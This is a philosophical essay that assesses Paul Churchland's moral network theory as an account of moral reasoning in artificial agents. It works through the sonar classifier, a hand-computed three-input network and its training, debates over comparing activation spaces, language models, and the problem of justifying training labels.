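# Moral network theory as an account of moral reasoning in artificial agents

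## What moral network theory claims, and what would make it adequate

According to moral network theory, people who learn right from wrong acquire a skill that is closer to recognising a face than to knowing a list of rules. On this view, the skill is in the connections between brain cells, which experience gradually adjusts. When a person meets a new situation, those connections match it to typical cases from the past, such as a cruel act or a fair division, and the closest match determines how she sees it. The philosopher Paul Churchland developed the theory, mainly in essays of the 1990s, and the philosopher Owen Flanagan named it.

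Churchland modelled the brain on artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. Later versions of these networks now run many artificial agents, which are programs or robots that choose actions to carry out a task, and some of those choices have a moral side. Churchland's theory of human morality has therefore become a candidate theory of moral reasoning in these agents, though it fits them so easily that the ease of the fit is itself a difficulty.

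### A child and a sonar device

Flanagan explains the theory by comparing a child to a submarine's sonar device, which has to tell mines from rocks by their echoes. Nobody knows a rule for separating the two that an engineer could program in, and the makers of mines try to disguise them, so the engineer trains the device instead. It outputs a guess, the trainer signals whether the guess was right, and over many rounds the device builds up a profile that separates mines from rocks quickly, though never perfectly. In *Anthropocentrism, Artificial Intelligence, and Moral Network Theory* (2002), the philosopher Victoria Davion quotes this comparison along with Flanagan's claim that children learn morality in a similar way. On his account, they learn to recognise an unfair sharing of treats, a found object that may belong to somebody, or unprovoked cruelty, and they learn what each situation calls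 for.

R. Paul Gorman and Terry Sejnowski reported such a device in 1988, an artificial neural network. It consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Training adjusts the weights little by little in response to a training signal, in this case the correct label for each echo. According to ibiblio's *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, the researchers had 111 echoes from a metal cylinder that stood in for a mine and 97 from rocks, each reduced to 60 numbers. The network took in these numbers and gave its answer at two output units. Between the input and output were up to 24 hidden units, whose joint activity is the network's internal representation of an echo. The network classified 73% of unfamiliar echoes correctly without hidden units and 90% with twelve. Three trained people scored between 88% and 97%,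 possibly with help from details in the raw sound that the network never received.

The 90% figure comes from trials in which Gorman and Sejnowski tried to balance the training and test echoes across the angles from which the sonar had struck its target. When they split the echoes at random instead, the same twelve-unit network scored 85%, and a few of the splits gave poor results, presumably because the training set held too few echoes from some angles. The random splits provided more training echoes, 192 against 104, so the range of angles mattered more than the number of echoes. According to the theory, a child who meets only a narrow range of moral cases should grow up with similar gaps in moral judgment.

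The comparison also has a weakness, because it leaves open who or what supplies the correct answers to moral questions. Somebody knew which echoes came from the cylinder because somebody had put it there, but nobody is in quite that position with moral cases.

### Where the theory came from

*Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (2026), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, recounts that from roughly 1986 Churchland approached philosophical problems mainly through the young science of artificial neural networks. His frequent collaborator Patricia Churchland leaned more towards neurobiology. Morality was one of several subjects to which he applied neural networks. The publication list at UC San Diego includes his essays on moral cognition from 1995, 1998 and 2000, but the central idea is older. Flanagan named the theory, but the idea, and apparently some of Flanagan's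 wording, came from Churchland. The passage about children that Davion quotes from Flanagan is almost word for word one that Andrew Ward's *Defending Ethical Naturalism* (2005) quotes from Churchland's earlier essay "Moral Facts and Moral Knowledge".

This idea rests on an unusual view of knowledge. Ward explains that for Churchland, knowledge is first of all knowing how to recognise complicated situations and respond to them, whereas philosophers have tended to treat it as having true sentences in the head. This view of knowledge also leads to a different view of categories. Churchland adopted the theory that the psychologist Eleanor Rosch developed in the 1970s, on which a thing belongs to a category if it has enough of the relevant features, with some counting more than others. Membership therefore comes in degrees, and some acts of cruelty are better examples of cruelty than others. The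 classical theory of concepts instead defines a category by a set of features that all its members have and nothing else has.

Churchland located these typical examples in a network's activation space, which has one dimension for each hidden unit. If a network has three hidden units, their activity levels at any moment are the coordinates of a point in a three-dimensional space. A prototype is a central region of the activation space that stands for a typical instance of some category.

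Two of his reasons for extending this picture to morals appear in Davion's paper. The first is that people can recognise cruelty or patience far better than they can define either, just as they can recognise a taste they cannot describe. The second is that the brain has no separate equipment for ethics: "The job may be special, but the tools available are the same." The first is easy to confirm, but it shows only that people know more than they can say. Fluent speakers cannot state most of the grammar of their own language, yet many linguists think they follow grammatical rules. The second reason is weaker still, because people use the same brain cells for long division, which follows explicit rules.

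By 2001 the theory had a small literature, and its contributors disagreed on some points. In *Making Moral Space*, a reply to Churchland, the philosopher Andy Clark accepted the network picture as common ground but said they differed on the role of moral talk and on what morality is. In *Natural Ethical Facts*, a dissertation from Churchland's university, Casebeer (2001) tried to treat morality as a natural phenomenon by combining evolution with connectionism, the study of minds as networks.

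### The picture of reasoning as rules applied to cases

Moral network theory rejects the view that people reason morally by storing general rules, working out which rule covers a case, and drawing the conclusion. On that view, someone might reason that lying is wrong and this would be a lie, so this would be wrong. In *Rules*, Churchland cites a textbook whose section on ethics opens by defining morality as a set of fundamental rules that guide action. He estimates that this definition captures the focus of at least ninety percent of what Western moral philosophers have written. He argues against the view with examples ranging from animals without language to pianists who cannot put their skill into words.

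Early artificial intelligence had a version of the same picture. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) describes the classical view of thought as the linear manipulation of discrete symbols by rigid rules, whereas connectionists see thought as activity that shifts by degrees across a whole network. Whether the two views exclude each other is still disputed. Chess programs show the classical approach at its best. With about thirty legal moves a turn, Churchland calculates, a program that looks two rounds ahead must compare 810,000 sequences of moves, and one that looks four rounds ahead must compare nearly a trillion. Clever pruning and enormous speed made this workable, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Churchland concludes that people cannot play chess this way because their nerve cells are far too slow. That seems right about people, but computers are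 fast enough to apply a great many rules in real time, so at least one of his reasons for rejecting rules does not carry over to artificial agents.

The classical approach did badly elsewhere. Drawing on the philosopher Beth Preston, Davion reports that AI researchers took abstract formal reasoning to be the essence of intelligence and then had trouble with everything else. Programs that could solve algebra problems could not work out how to get a cat out from under a bed, and a program that handled fairly advanced word problems could not understand a story that a three-year-old could. Vision and movement, which researchers had expected to be easy, proved very hard. Language models, which are neural networks, now follow children's stories without trouble, so the problem was the method, not machines in general. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that connectionist techniques have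 spread very widely, even though few people still call themselves connectionists.

Davion asks why the rule-based picture lasted so long in both fields. She writes as an ecological feminist, and philosophers in this school argue that Western culture divides the world into opposed pairs (reason and nature, mind and body, masculine and feminine, human and animal) and ranks one side of each pair above the other. Davion argues that this tradition made it seem obvious that intelligence is abstract reasoning and that morality is the rational application of rules. It also explains the feeling, which Churchland expected some readers to have, that locating moral knowledge in the physical brain devalues it. If moral response is more like perception, animals may be capable of it to some degree, and she cites reports of chimpanzees that seemed to react to unjust treatment. She thinks the assumptions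 were so intuitive that no one felt the need to defend them, and she does not accuse AI researchers of meaning any harm.

She also says explicitly that she is not arguing that moral network theory is the correct model for humans or other animals. She explains why people resist the theory, but this doesn't show that it is true, because people can resist a false theory for bad reasons. She discusses AI as a second case of the same prejudice in favour of reason, and doesn't ask whether an artificial agent could reason morally.

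Hawkins (2018), in *Anthropocentrism, Logocentrism, And Neural Networks*, goes further and credits Davion with foreseeing that both disciplines would move towards a view of intelligence and moral reasoning as widely distributed through the living world. The credit is partly fair for AI, where trained networks have widely displaced hand-written rules. But the most prominent of those networks learn largely from human text, so their success is odd support for a critique of the high rank that Western thought gives to language. Their success is also very weak evidence about the moral capacities of animals.

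### What changes when the agent is a machine

Suppose a care robot's elderly user has skipped her tablets and asked it not to tell her daughter. A verdict on what the robot may do, such as "it is permissible to tell the daughter", is a moral judgement, however it came about. Moral reasoning is weighing, drawing out and revising considerations for or against such a verdict. The robot has reasoned only if some process in it weighed the danger of a missed dose against the user's privacy, and could have reached the opposite verdict if the tablets had been vitamins. Flanagan's sonar device makes judgements of a kind but does no reasoning, so the comparison supports at most half of what a theory of moral reasoning needs.

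Language models make the distinction harder to apply. A language model is a large neural network trained first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. Given a description of the case of the tablets, it can write a paragraph that weighs health against privacy, followed by a verdict. The paragraph has the form of reasoning, but a reader can't tell from the paragraph alone whether the weighing produced the verdict or merely accompanied it.

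As an account of people, moral network theory is a hypothesis about the brain that neuroscience could show to be false, but part of it is true by construction for a trained network. Engineers built the network out of weighted connections, and nothing else in it could turn a question into an answer, so the weights produce every moral verdict it gives. Because the same is true of its French translations and arithmetic mistakes, pointing to the weights does not explain any particular output, just as pointing to the transistors does not explain why a chess program gave up its queen.

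The theory also claims that the weights work by matching a situation to learned prototypes, not by applying a stored rule. Building an agent as a neural network does not guarantee this, because training could in principle lead to either. For example, a network's weights could exactly implement the rule "never deceive the user". The dispute about machines is therefore over how training organises the weights, and whether a description of that organisation would explain why an agent reached one verdict and not another.

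Researchers have begun to supply such descriptions. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) uses probes, small classifiers that test whether a network's internal activity carries a particular piece of information. Earlier work in the same series used a single probe to distinguish moral from neutral content, and found the difference in nearly all of a model's layers. The newer study trains six probes, one for each category of moral concern in Moral Foundations Theory, a scheme from psychology, and describes the resulting geometry. This geometry was similar across two network designs and stable in models from one billion to seven billion weights. Because this is a claim about structure that could have turned out false, it is more informative than merely attributing a model's verdicts to its weights. It doesn't explain those verdicts, though, because a probe can detect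 information that plays no part in the model's output, and because the study looked at base models, which have not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants.

### Four tests of adequacy

A theory of moral reasoning in artificial agents should describe how verdicts arise, explain successes and failures, account for justification, and guide design. Moral network theory could do any one of these well and still fail at the others.

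To describe how a network reasons about moral questions, the theory must do more than point to the network's weights. If the theory is right, cases that the network treats alike should lie near each other in its activation space, and shifting a case towards a different prototype should change the verdict. The theory would fail this test if the verdicts followed an explicit rule or depended on something with no moral content, such as the length of the question.

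An explanation of a network's successes and failures should let us predict them. Anyone who knew which angles were missing from the sonar training set could have predicted where the network would go wrong. Similarly, if a moral network's examples of taking things without permission all involved strangers, we should expect it to misjudge a teenager who borrows her mother's car without asking, probably by calling it theft. If the theory only lets us say, after a mistake, that the network activated the wrong prototype, it doesn't explain the mistake, because that description would fit any mistake.

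Philosophers have criticized moral network theory most strongly over justification. Following Flanagan, Ward divides a scientific approach to ethics into two parts, one explaining how people come to their moral beliefs and the other explaining why some norms are better than others. Moral network theory clearly addresses the first. Churchland recognized the difficulty with the second, and asked whether a child's moral training amounts to learning "genuine Moral Truths, or to mere socialization". He measures knowledge by the quality of a person's continuing performance, which raises the question of who judges that performance. A network trained on the ratings of a community that approves of cruelty to outsiders could do very well by those ratings.

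Ward thinks that John Dewey's pragmatism can close the gap without making morality merely relative to a society, though Flanagan had doubts about moral progress. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science takes the more modest position that if right and wrong are products of human minds and societies, studying how people make moral judgments can help us understand how they ought to make them. That may be so, but the daughter who asks whether the robot was right to keep quiet needs to know more than that its verdict resembles ones people have approved.

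The practical test of the theory is whether it can guide design. The developer of the care robot must decide whether to write rules about disclosure, train the robot on examples or combine the two, and what to change after a bad decision. An adequate theory should favour some of these choices over others. It might imply that she should widen the range of her examples before adding to their number, and that a written prohibition alone will not enable the robot to recognise the situations it applies to. If the theory is compatible with whatever she builds, because every trained network has weights, it cannot help her choose.

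## How weighted connections turn a situation into a moral verdict

Moral network theory explains a verdict by the match between a situation and a learned prototype. Such a match is easiest to understand in a network small enough to work out by hand. The example used here has three inputs, one hidden unit and one output, with invented weights, and covers only the question of when it is wrong to injure someone.

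### The forward pass

The first step is to encode the situation as numbers. The three inputs stand for injury, consent and deception, and each is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. A stabbing is then (1, 0, 0), an operation that the patient has agreed to is (1, 1, 0), and an operation that she agreed to only because the surgeon lied to her is (1, 1, 1). Much of the moral judgment is made before any weights are applied, because someone had to decide that these three features matter and that a surgeon's cut counts as an injury. The encoding also gives 0 for consent both to a patient who refused and to a patient whom nobody asked, so the network cannot distinguish the two cases, whatever its weights.

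The hidden unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, along with a constant called the bias. It then passes the sum through the logistic function, s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The output unit does the same with the hidden unit's activity, h, and the result, y, is the network's estimate of how wrong the act is:

h = s(4·injury − 4·consent + 0·deception − 2)

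y = s(5h − 2.5)

For the stabbing, the sum at the hidden unit is 4 − 2 = 2, so h = s(2) = 0.88. The sum at the output is 5 × 0.88 − 2.5 = 1.9, so y = 0.87. In the honest operation, consent lowers the hidden unit's sum by 4 to −2, so h = 0.12 and y = 0.13. The deceived patient's operation also scores 0.13, because deception has a weight of 0. Engineers call this calculation, from inputs to output, the forward pass.

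The prototypes are points in the hidden layer's activation space, which is a line from 0 to 1 because there is only one hidden unit. Injuries without consent land at 0.88 and injuries with consent at 0.12, and these two points can serve as the prototypes of an assault and a legitimate operation. The output y crosses 0.5 when the hidden activation h crosses 0.5, which is halfway between them. If any y above 0.5 counts as the verdict "wrong", the network always gives the verdict of the nearer prototype, although it never measures a distance or looks up a stored case.

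The arithmetic also fits the psychology that Churchland borrowed from Rosch. Ward explains that in the version closest to Churchland's, having enough of the relevant features means reaching a critical sum, which is zero at this hidden unit. One could equally describe the network as following the rule that injury without consent is wrong. With three inputs the two descriptions are equivalent, and the choice between them matters only in larger networks, such as the one the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained on cases of killing and letting die.

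### How one correction spreads

The network is mistaken about the deceived patient, and training can correct it. Suppose a trainer presents her case with a target of 1, for "wrong" (who is entitled to set the target is a separate problem). Training needs a loss, a number that measures how bad the output is. A common choice is the cross-entropy, which for a target of 1 is −ln y. With y at 0.13 the loss is 2.04, and it would be 0 if y were 1. Each weight then moves in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount that depends on how strongly the weight affects it, multiplied by a step size called the learning rate, here 1. The calculation runs backwards from the output:

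1. With this loss, the error at the output is simply the target minus the output, 1 − 0.13 = 0.87.
2. The output bias rises by the whole error, from −2.5 to −1.63. The output weight rises by the error times h, which is 0.87 × 0.12 = 0.10, so it goes from 5 to 5.10.
3. The hidden unit's share of the error is 0.87, times the old output weight of 5, times the slope of the logistic function at that point, h(1 − h) = 0.105. That comes to 0.457.
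4. The weight of every input that was 1 rises by 0.457, and so does the hidden bias. Injury goes from 4 to 4.46, consent from −4 to −3.54, deception from 0 to 0.46, and the bias from −2 to −1.54.

On a second forward pass, the deceived patient's case has a hidden sum of −0.17, so h is 0.46 and y is 0.67. The correction worked, but it also changed verdicts on cases the trainer never presented. The last column of the table shows the effect of a further correction, in which the trainer presents honest surgery with a target of 0.

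| Case | Before | After correcting the deceived case | After also correcting honest surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury without consent | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Consent won by deception | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Honest surgery | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| None of the three features | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

After the first correction, the network classifies honest surgery as wrong by a small margin. This happens because the four equal increases of 0.457 in step 4 raise the hidden sum for the deceived patient, and three of them (injury, consent and bias) also apply to honest surgery. Only the increase on deception is specific to the lie. The change to the output bias affects every case, which is why an act with none of the three features rises to 0.32. In the activation space, honest surgery has moved from 0.12 to 0.35, and the border between right and wrong has moved down from 0.5 to 0.32.

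Correcting the honest surgery case brings its score back to 0.14, but it also lowers the deceived case to 0.17. The two corrections nearly cancel out, except that the deception weight stays at 0.46 because the honest case has a 0 for deception. Repeating both corrections gives 0.29 for the deceived case and 0.20 for the honest one, and further passes widen the gap. A single correction doesn't show which feature it was for. The network can learn that only from two cases that are alike except that one includes the lie.

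Even this pair of examples isn't enough. Suppose the other numbers return to their original values and the weight on deception becomes 4. The deceived patient's case now scores 0.87 and honest surgery 0.13, as they should. But a harmless lie told to keep a birthday party secret also scores 0.87. Other combinations of weights avoid this result, but nothing in training favors them unless the examples include harmless lies.

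The same spread carries a correction about one deceived patient over to another whom the trainer has never heard of, so it is not in itself a defect. The learning rate of 1 also exaggerates it, since engineers normally take much smaller steps over many examples at once. Still, the example supports the theory's warning about a narrow moral upbringing. Churchland adds that the order of the examples matters, with simple skills learned first and subtler ones built on them. That seems right here too, because the network has to learn that consent can excuse an injury before it can learn that a lie undoes the excuse.

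### The sonar network of 1988

Gorman and Sejnowski's sonar network learned the same way but was larger, with 744 connections in its twelve-unit version. According to ibiblio, its weights started as random numbers between −0.3 and 0.3, and training ran through the full set of examples 300 times. By the end, the network correctly classified 99.8% of the echoes it had trained on, so nearly all its remaining mistakes were on new echoes.

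Most of the benefit of hidden units came from the first few. The network classified 86% of unfamiliar echoes correctly with two hidden units and 90% with twelve. With 24, it classified every training echo correctly, but its score on unfamiliar echoes fell slightly to 89%. Adding hidden units can let a network fit its training examples perfectly without improving its accuracy on new ones.

Gorman and Sejnowski also compared their network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores every example and gives a new echo the label of the closest one. This classifier has no hidden units, no weights to train and no prototypes, yet it was right 82.7% of the time on the sonar data. The trained network did better, but the margin was too small for its accuracy alone to show that it had formed prototypes. Similarly, if a moral classifier agreed with people nine times in ten, that alone would not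 show that it had formed prototypes. Someone would have to look at how its hidden units arrange the cases.

### Faces and moral categories

Churchland's favourite illustration of such an arrangement is a network for recognising faces. It is trained on photographs to separate faces from other things, male faces from female ones, and a handful of named people from one another. Before training, every photograph produces noise in the hidden units. Afterwards, the activation space has a region for faces and a region for everything else. The face region has male and female parts, which contain a small hot spot for each person the network has learned to recognise.

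Matthew Brown, a former student of Churchland's who writes on the Blog of the APA, describes the space as a map. Typical male and female faces lie in the middle of their regions, exaggerated ones at the far ends, and faces that are hard to place near the border. For the map to be accurate, he says, the training photographs have to be representative of the faces the network will process later, and the difference between male and female has to be a real dimension along which faces vary.

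Churchland conjectured that people have a space of the same kind for morals. It first separates morally significant acts from insignificant ones, then divides the significant ones into bad and praiseworthy. The bad region contains smaller regions for lying, cheating, betraying, stealing, tormenting and murdering. Similar vices lie close together, and very different acts lie far apart. A second space, for the activity that drives the muscles, turns recognition into behaviour. He based the moral space on reflection about ordinary moral categories, not on measurements of a trained network or a brain.

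The comparison with faces is weaker than it looks, because a photograph contains everything the network needs to identify the person, whereas consent, ownership and promises often can't be seen in the scene where they matter. The small network above avoided this difficulty because somebody had already coded consent as a 1 or a 0. The branching arrangement is also too rigid. If lying is a region inside the bad region, then a lie that hides a refugee from a murderer has to be either bad or not really a lie. A network can avoid this problem because regions in a space of many dimensions can partly overlap, so lies can fall on both sides of the border between bad and praiseworthy. But then a case's nearness to the prototype of lying is no longer enough to determine the verdict.

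### Ambiguity, conflict and recurrent connections

On Churchland's account, seeing that an act is cruel means having a pattern of activity, several layers of nerve cells in from the senses, that is close enough to a learned prototype of cruelty. If so, moral perception, like other perception, should depend on context, attention and what the person has just seen. People should also jump to moral conclusions, because trained networks tend to treat incomplete inputs as instances of whatever they most resemble. Brown calls this vector completion and counts it among the networks' strengths. In moral matters it can help or mislead, as when a passer-by has a second to decide whether a man kneeling on another man's chest is assaulting him or giving first aid.

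Churchland cites a patient of the neurologists Antonio and Hanna Damasio, known as Boswell, whose brain infection had damaged both temporal lobes. His eyesight was normal, but he made up innocent explanations for pictures of potentially violent scenes. The case fits the idea that seeing evil is a trained skill that depends on a particular part of the brain. But Boswell also could not read negative emotions in faces, so he may have had all his moral prototypes intact and lacked one of the main inputs to them.

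For Churchland, a situation is ambiguous when it tends to activate two prototypes that call for incompatible actions. His example is a person who has heard someone make a trivial but hurtful remark about her friend. Telling the friend would be honest, and keeping quiet would be kind. The small network can produce an output that looks like a tie. Suppose a patient agreed to an operation while half sedated, so that consent is 0.5. The hidden sum is 4 − 2 − 2 = 0, so h is 0.5 and y is 0.5. A light shove without consent, with injury at 0.5 and consent at 0, also gives a y of 0.5. The output is the same for a real dilemma and a minor matter, so an agent would need more than that number to decide whether to ask for advice.

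So far the network has been feedforward, with activity flowing only from input to output. Such a network always gives the same output for the same input while its weights stay fixed. Recurrent connections carry activity back to earlier units, or to the same unit a moment later, so the output also depends on the state the network was already in. We can add one to the example by having the hidden unit also receive 6 × (its previous activity − 0.5) on each pass. We then present the half-sedated patient again in two runs that differ only in the case the network has just processed. If that case was a stabbing, the hidden activity starts at 0.88, rises to 0.93 and stays there, with a wrongness of 0.90. If it was an honest operation, the activity falls to 0.07 and the wrongness to 0.10.

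The new connection also makes the network's initial verdict hard to change. After the stabbing, raising consent from 0.5 to 0.55 leaves the verdict at 0.88, which still clearly means "wrong". Raising consent to 0.65 flips the verdict. Churchland similarly describes a person in moral conflict as someone whose view of a situation flips back and forth as one of its features becomes more or less prominent. He sees moral argument as largely an attempt to cause such a flip in someone else.

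The example also shows how two people with the same upbringing and the same moral categories can disagree about a case, since they may come to it with different information or experiences. Churchland thinks such disagreements are inevitable. He distinguishes them from a deeper kind, in which training has given two people differently structured activation spaces, making even communication difficult. However, calling a disagreement deep in this sense requires comparing the two spaces, and some philosophers deny that this is possible.

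### Whether two networks can share a prototype

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, continued an argument with Churchland that they had begun in 1992. Churchland holds that two concepts are similar if they occupy similar positions in an activation space. But whether nearness in a space amounts to similarity depends on what its dimensions stand for. Neighbours in a face space may look alike if one dimension stands for the width of the nose, but probably won't if it stands for the weight of the face's owner. Two people also rarely share all their dimensions. One may think of Nebraska partly by its distance from Guadalajara, while the other has never heard of Guadalajara. Fodor and Lepore conclude that similarity between concepts in different spaces is undefined unless someone first establishes which dimensions mean the same, which brings back the old problem of sameness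 of meaning.

The objection matters for artificial agents because their networks differ so much. One robot might take in three hand-coded features and another the pixels from a camera in a hospital ward. If the first has an activity of 0.88 in its only hidden unit and the second has a pattern of activity across two hundred units, it seems meaningless to ask whether the two patterns are close.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered the original objection by comparing distances within each space, which avoids having to match positions between spaces. Two maps of the same country may differ in scale and orientation, but the distances between cities still show that the country is the same. Laakso and Cottrell present the same samples to both networks and record the hidden activity for each sample. For each network, they then calculate the distance between every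 pair of samples as the square root of the summed squared differences in activity, which gives m(m − 1)/2 distances for m samples. They measure similarity by the correlation between the two lists of distances, so the networks can have different numbers of hidden units.

They tried the method on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Some networks received light readings at twelve wavelengths as decimals, others received the same readings as binary digits, and others as patterns spread over several units. A fourth group received only each sample's number in a list, which carried some information because the list was ordered by colour. Networks with the same kind of input but different random starting weights arranged the colours very similarly, with correlations above 0.87. Correlations across the three kinds of light reading were still above 0.8.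 In a second experiment, the networks had between three and ten hidden units, and correlations between those with the same kind of input averaged about 0.93.

These results answer part of the objection. Networks of different sizes can share a structure, and they don't merely copy it from their inputs, since the hidden arrangement correlated with the input arrangement at only 0.23 for the light readings. The evidence is weaker for networks with different inputs. The three encodings of the light readings were not very different, since they already correlated with each other at between 0.6 and nearly 1. When Laakso and Cottrell compared networks that used light readings with networks that used list numbers, the correlation was lower, and in the second experiment it fell to about 0.3. They suspect that shorter training caused this, but agreement was still weakest where the inputs had least in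 common, which is the situation Fodor and Lepore had in mind.

Churchland called the work "a decisive answer" to Fodor and Lepore's challenge and adjusted his theory to it. He now held that a point in activation space gets its meaning from its position relative to other meaningful points and from its causal connections to things in the world, rather than from its position along the axes. Fodor and Lepore replied that he had confused two kinds of space. The axes of a neural space are neurons, whereas the axes of a space of meanings are properties such as hardness or weight. Even if a method can match states across brains of different sizes, it takes a further argument to show that it matches meanings. Suppose two people agree on the hardness, colour and weight of rocks, but only one of them thinks that rocks are alive. Fodor and Lepore doubt that agreement on three dimensions makes their concepts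 of a rock similar.

The rock example does less damage to Churchland's revised view than to his earlier one. Somebody who thinks that rocks are alive will presumably place them nearer to turtles than other people do, and a comparison of distances would show this. The demand for a further argument is harder to meet, as moral cases show. If we reverse the signs in the last step of the small network, so that y = s(−5h + 2.5), the hidden activity stays the same for every possible case, and Laakso and Cottrell's measure gives a perfect score of 1. The hidden unit also responds to the same features of the world in both networks, as Churchland's second condition requires. Yet the stabbing now scores 0.13 and the honest operation 0.87. The two networks sort situations identically but their verdicts differ on all of them, much as a sadist and a kind person may agree on which acts are cruel. A shared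 activation space is therefore evidence that two networks represent situations in the same way, but whether their verdicts agree depends on the later weights.

Fodor and Lepore also object that similarity is the wrong tool for explaining behaviour even where it can be measured. Any two things are similar in some respect, and it matters which. A landscape with a tiger in it is very similar to the same landscape without one, but a large part of the purpose of thinking is to respond differently to the two. Likewise, the deceived patient's operation resembles the honest one in everything but the lie. Moral network theory has a fairly good answer, because training changes which respects count. The original network, with a weight of 0 on deception, put the two operations at the same point, and training on contrasting cases began to separate them. But this answer explains behaviour by the weights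 and examples that determined similarity, rather than by similarity itself.

The measurement problem now extends well beyond this dispute. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes the field as "hopelessly replete with competing methods" for comparing neural systems. Many of these methods, like Laakso and Cottrell's, compare the shapes in which two systems arrange their responses. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues examined the most popular later version of that idea, representational similarity analysis, which researchers use to compare brains with artificial networks. They argue that its contradictory findings could arise because researchers draw mistaken conclusions about mechanism from the scores. Townsend (2023) extended Laakso and Cottrell's own method to networks with more varied settings to test Churchland's account of representation against rival ones. The finding that moral categories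 have a similar geometry in two designs of language model also depends on this kind of comparison, so the same caution about inferring mechanism applies to it.

### What is different in a language model

A present-day language model still consists of units and weights, and each step still involves weighted sums, but its input is text rather than ready-made features like the small network's 1 for consent. The model breaks the text into words and parts of words and turns each piece into a list of numbers, typically thousands of them. Dozens of layers then revise these lists. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the list for one piece of text draw on the lists for others, so the list for "agreed" can differ when the sentence also contains "after he lied to her". The model has to compute features such as consent from the text, using billions of weights.

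The model outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text, and it has no output unit for wrongness either. The program picks one piece, adds it to the text and runs the forward pass again, and the resulting words are the model's verdict on the surgeon. When the model is asked about the operation, the program may run hundreds of forward passes before the word "wrong" appears, each one processing everything the model has written so far.

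Brown considers the changes in design since Churchland's time "mostly insignificant from a philosophical point of view". He argues that language models still represent things by patterns of activity across layers of units, and that their architecture performs some of the functions Churchland had assigned to recurrent connections. He is probably right about representation, since prototypes, borders and distances make sense in a space of any size. The repeated passes are harder to dismiss, because a language model's verdict may depend on a long series of points and on sentences written along the way, rather than on a single point in a single space as in the small network. The nearest prototype at any one moment could therefore explain rather little.

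Brown also stresses a difference in the inputs. Churchland's networks mostly took in images and sounds, while a language model learns largely from what people have written. If human writing reflects the structure of the world, Brown expects the model's internal maps to reflect it too, but indirectly, through a medium that Churchland himself often criticised as a poor way of representing things. Text could help a model learn moral categories, because people often write about promises, which a camera cannot detect. But it could also distort those categories, because people write far more about the betrayals that shocked them than about the ordinary days when everybody kept their word.

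## Where the correct answers for training come from

The surgery example assumed that the trainer was right to call the deceived patient's operation wrong. Suppose she had thought that surgeons may lie to patients for their own good, and had set the target at 0. The loss would have been −ln(1 − 0.13), or 0.14 instead of 2.04, and training would have barely changed the network. The arithmetic doesn't favour either target, so a network learns from a mistaken training signal as readily as from a correct one.

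If someone had swapped the labels for the metal cylinder and the rocks, the sonar network would have learned the swapped labels, but anyone who hauled up a target would have seen the error. A moral learner trained on the wrong labels has no comparable check. Churchland describes the human version of this problem. He says children who grow up in damaged surroundings may learn very well, but the prototypes they learn work only there, and crudely, and cause trouble in society at large. This seems true of a boy who has learned to treat every stranger's glance as a challenge. But comparing him with society at large leaves open whether that society learned the right answers, since a whole society can be as badly trained as a household.

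### Explaining a norm and defending it

To address this problem, Flanagan distinguishes explaining how people acquire their norms from showing that some norms are better than others. The second task also covers the norms people use to choose their norms. Flanagan, Sarkissian and Wong illustrate the difference in *Naturalizing Ethics* with a child who behaves well because she believes that Santa Claus will otherwise bring her coal. The belief explains her behavior, but no sensible adult would offer it as a justification. She should still behave well, for other reasons. A complete account of the weights in her brain would show how she acquired the belief and why it motivates her, but it would not include those other reasons.

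Flanagan and his co-authors accept David Hume's point that nobody can deduce what ought to be from premises that only describe what is, but they deny that this makes facts irrelevant. They compare moral norms to the rules of logic and statistics, which don't describe how people think, since most people reason badly about samples. People arrived at those rules by observing which ways of reasoning succeed and which fail. On this view, people arrive at moral norms in the same way, and the support for them is likewise good evidence rather than proof. Flanagan, Sarkissian and Wong add in *What Is the Nature of Morality?* that engineers also rely on such evidence, and nobody doubts that there are better and worse ways to build a bridge.

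The comparison works only if people can tell success from failure. Everyone agrees that a collapsed bridge has failed, but two people can watch the same marriage or prison for years and disagree about whether it is working. *Naturalizing Ethics* proposes human needs as the test. People need peace, security and friendship, and they live in groups whose members depend on one another, so a morality has to restrain conflict and make cooperation possible. This test rules out many possible moralities, but it helps less when needs conflict, as with the care robot whose user needs both her tablets and her privacy.

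### Churchland and Flanagan on moral progress

Churchland's own answer is that people have to work out what counts as a just distribution by the methods through which they make moral and political progress, which he thinks closely resemble those of science. He says a theory of moral cognition would not be a theory of just distribution, any more than a theory of how astronomers' brains work would be a theory of the stars.

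In science, a community trains its young in a set of prototypes, lives and experiments with them, and revises them when they fail. Churchland holds that moral communities do the same over centuries. They teach their children certain prototypes of fair dealing or cruelty, impose them on adults who stray from them, and find out what life under them is like. Legislatures and courts play the role of laboratories and journals, because they record what happened, keep precedents and outlive the people who work in them. A community can therefore reach an understanding that no individual could reach in one lifetime. Churchland even finds a moral equivalent of the great unifying theories in science. He compares Thomas Hobbes's attempt to present all obligations as terms of a social contract to the discovery that planets move as projectiles do.

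Churchland concludes that moral progress is as possible and as likely as scientific progress, because moral and scientific learning use the same brain mechanisms and rather similar institutions. An obvious objection is that science studies a reality that stays the same whatever people think of it, while laws and customs are human products. He replies that both subjects have a fixed part and a changeable part. The laws of nature and basic human nature are fixed, while technology and the institutions built on human nature can change. A prosperous city is both a technological and an institutional achievement. He postpones the question of whether science itself makes progress.

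Churchland also thinks that moral progress has happened, and his main example is the Enlightenment. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre regards that period as a loss because it broke up the close communities in which people used to acquire the virtues. Churchland replies that medicine, astrology and alchemy formed an equally close-knit world with its own skills for some two thousand years, and few people want it back. He values the Enlightenment less for any particular moral doctrine than for the habit of tolerating different ways of life and the institutions for comparing them.

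Flanagan doubts that much moral change is progress. In Churchland's account of his view, moral change has no direction, and people adjust their norms to whatever economic and social conditions they are in.

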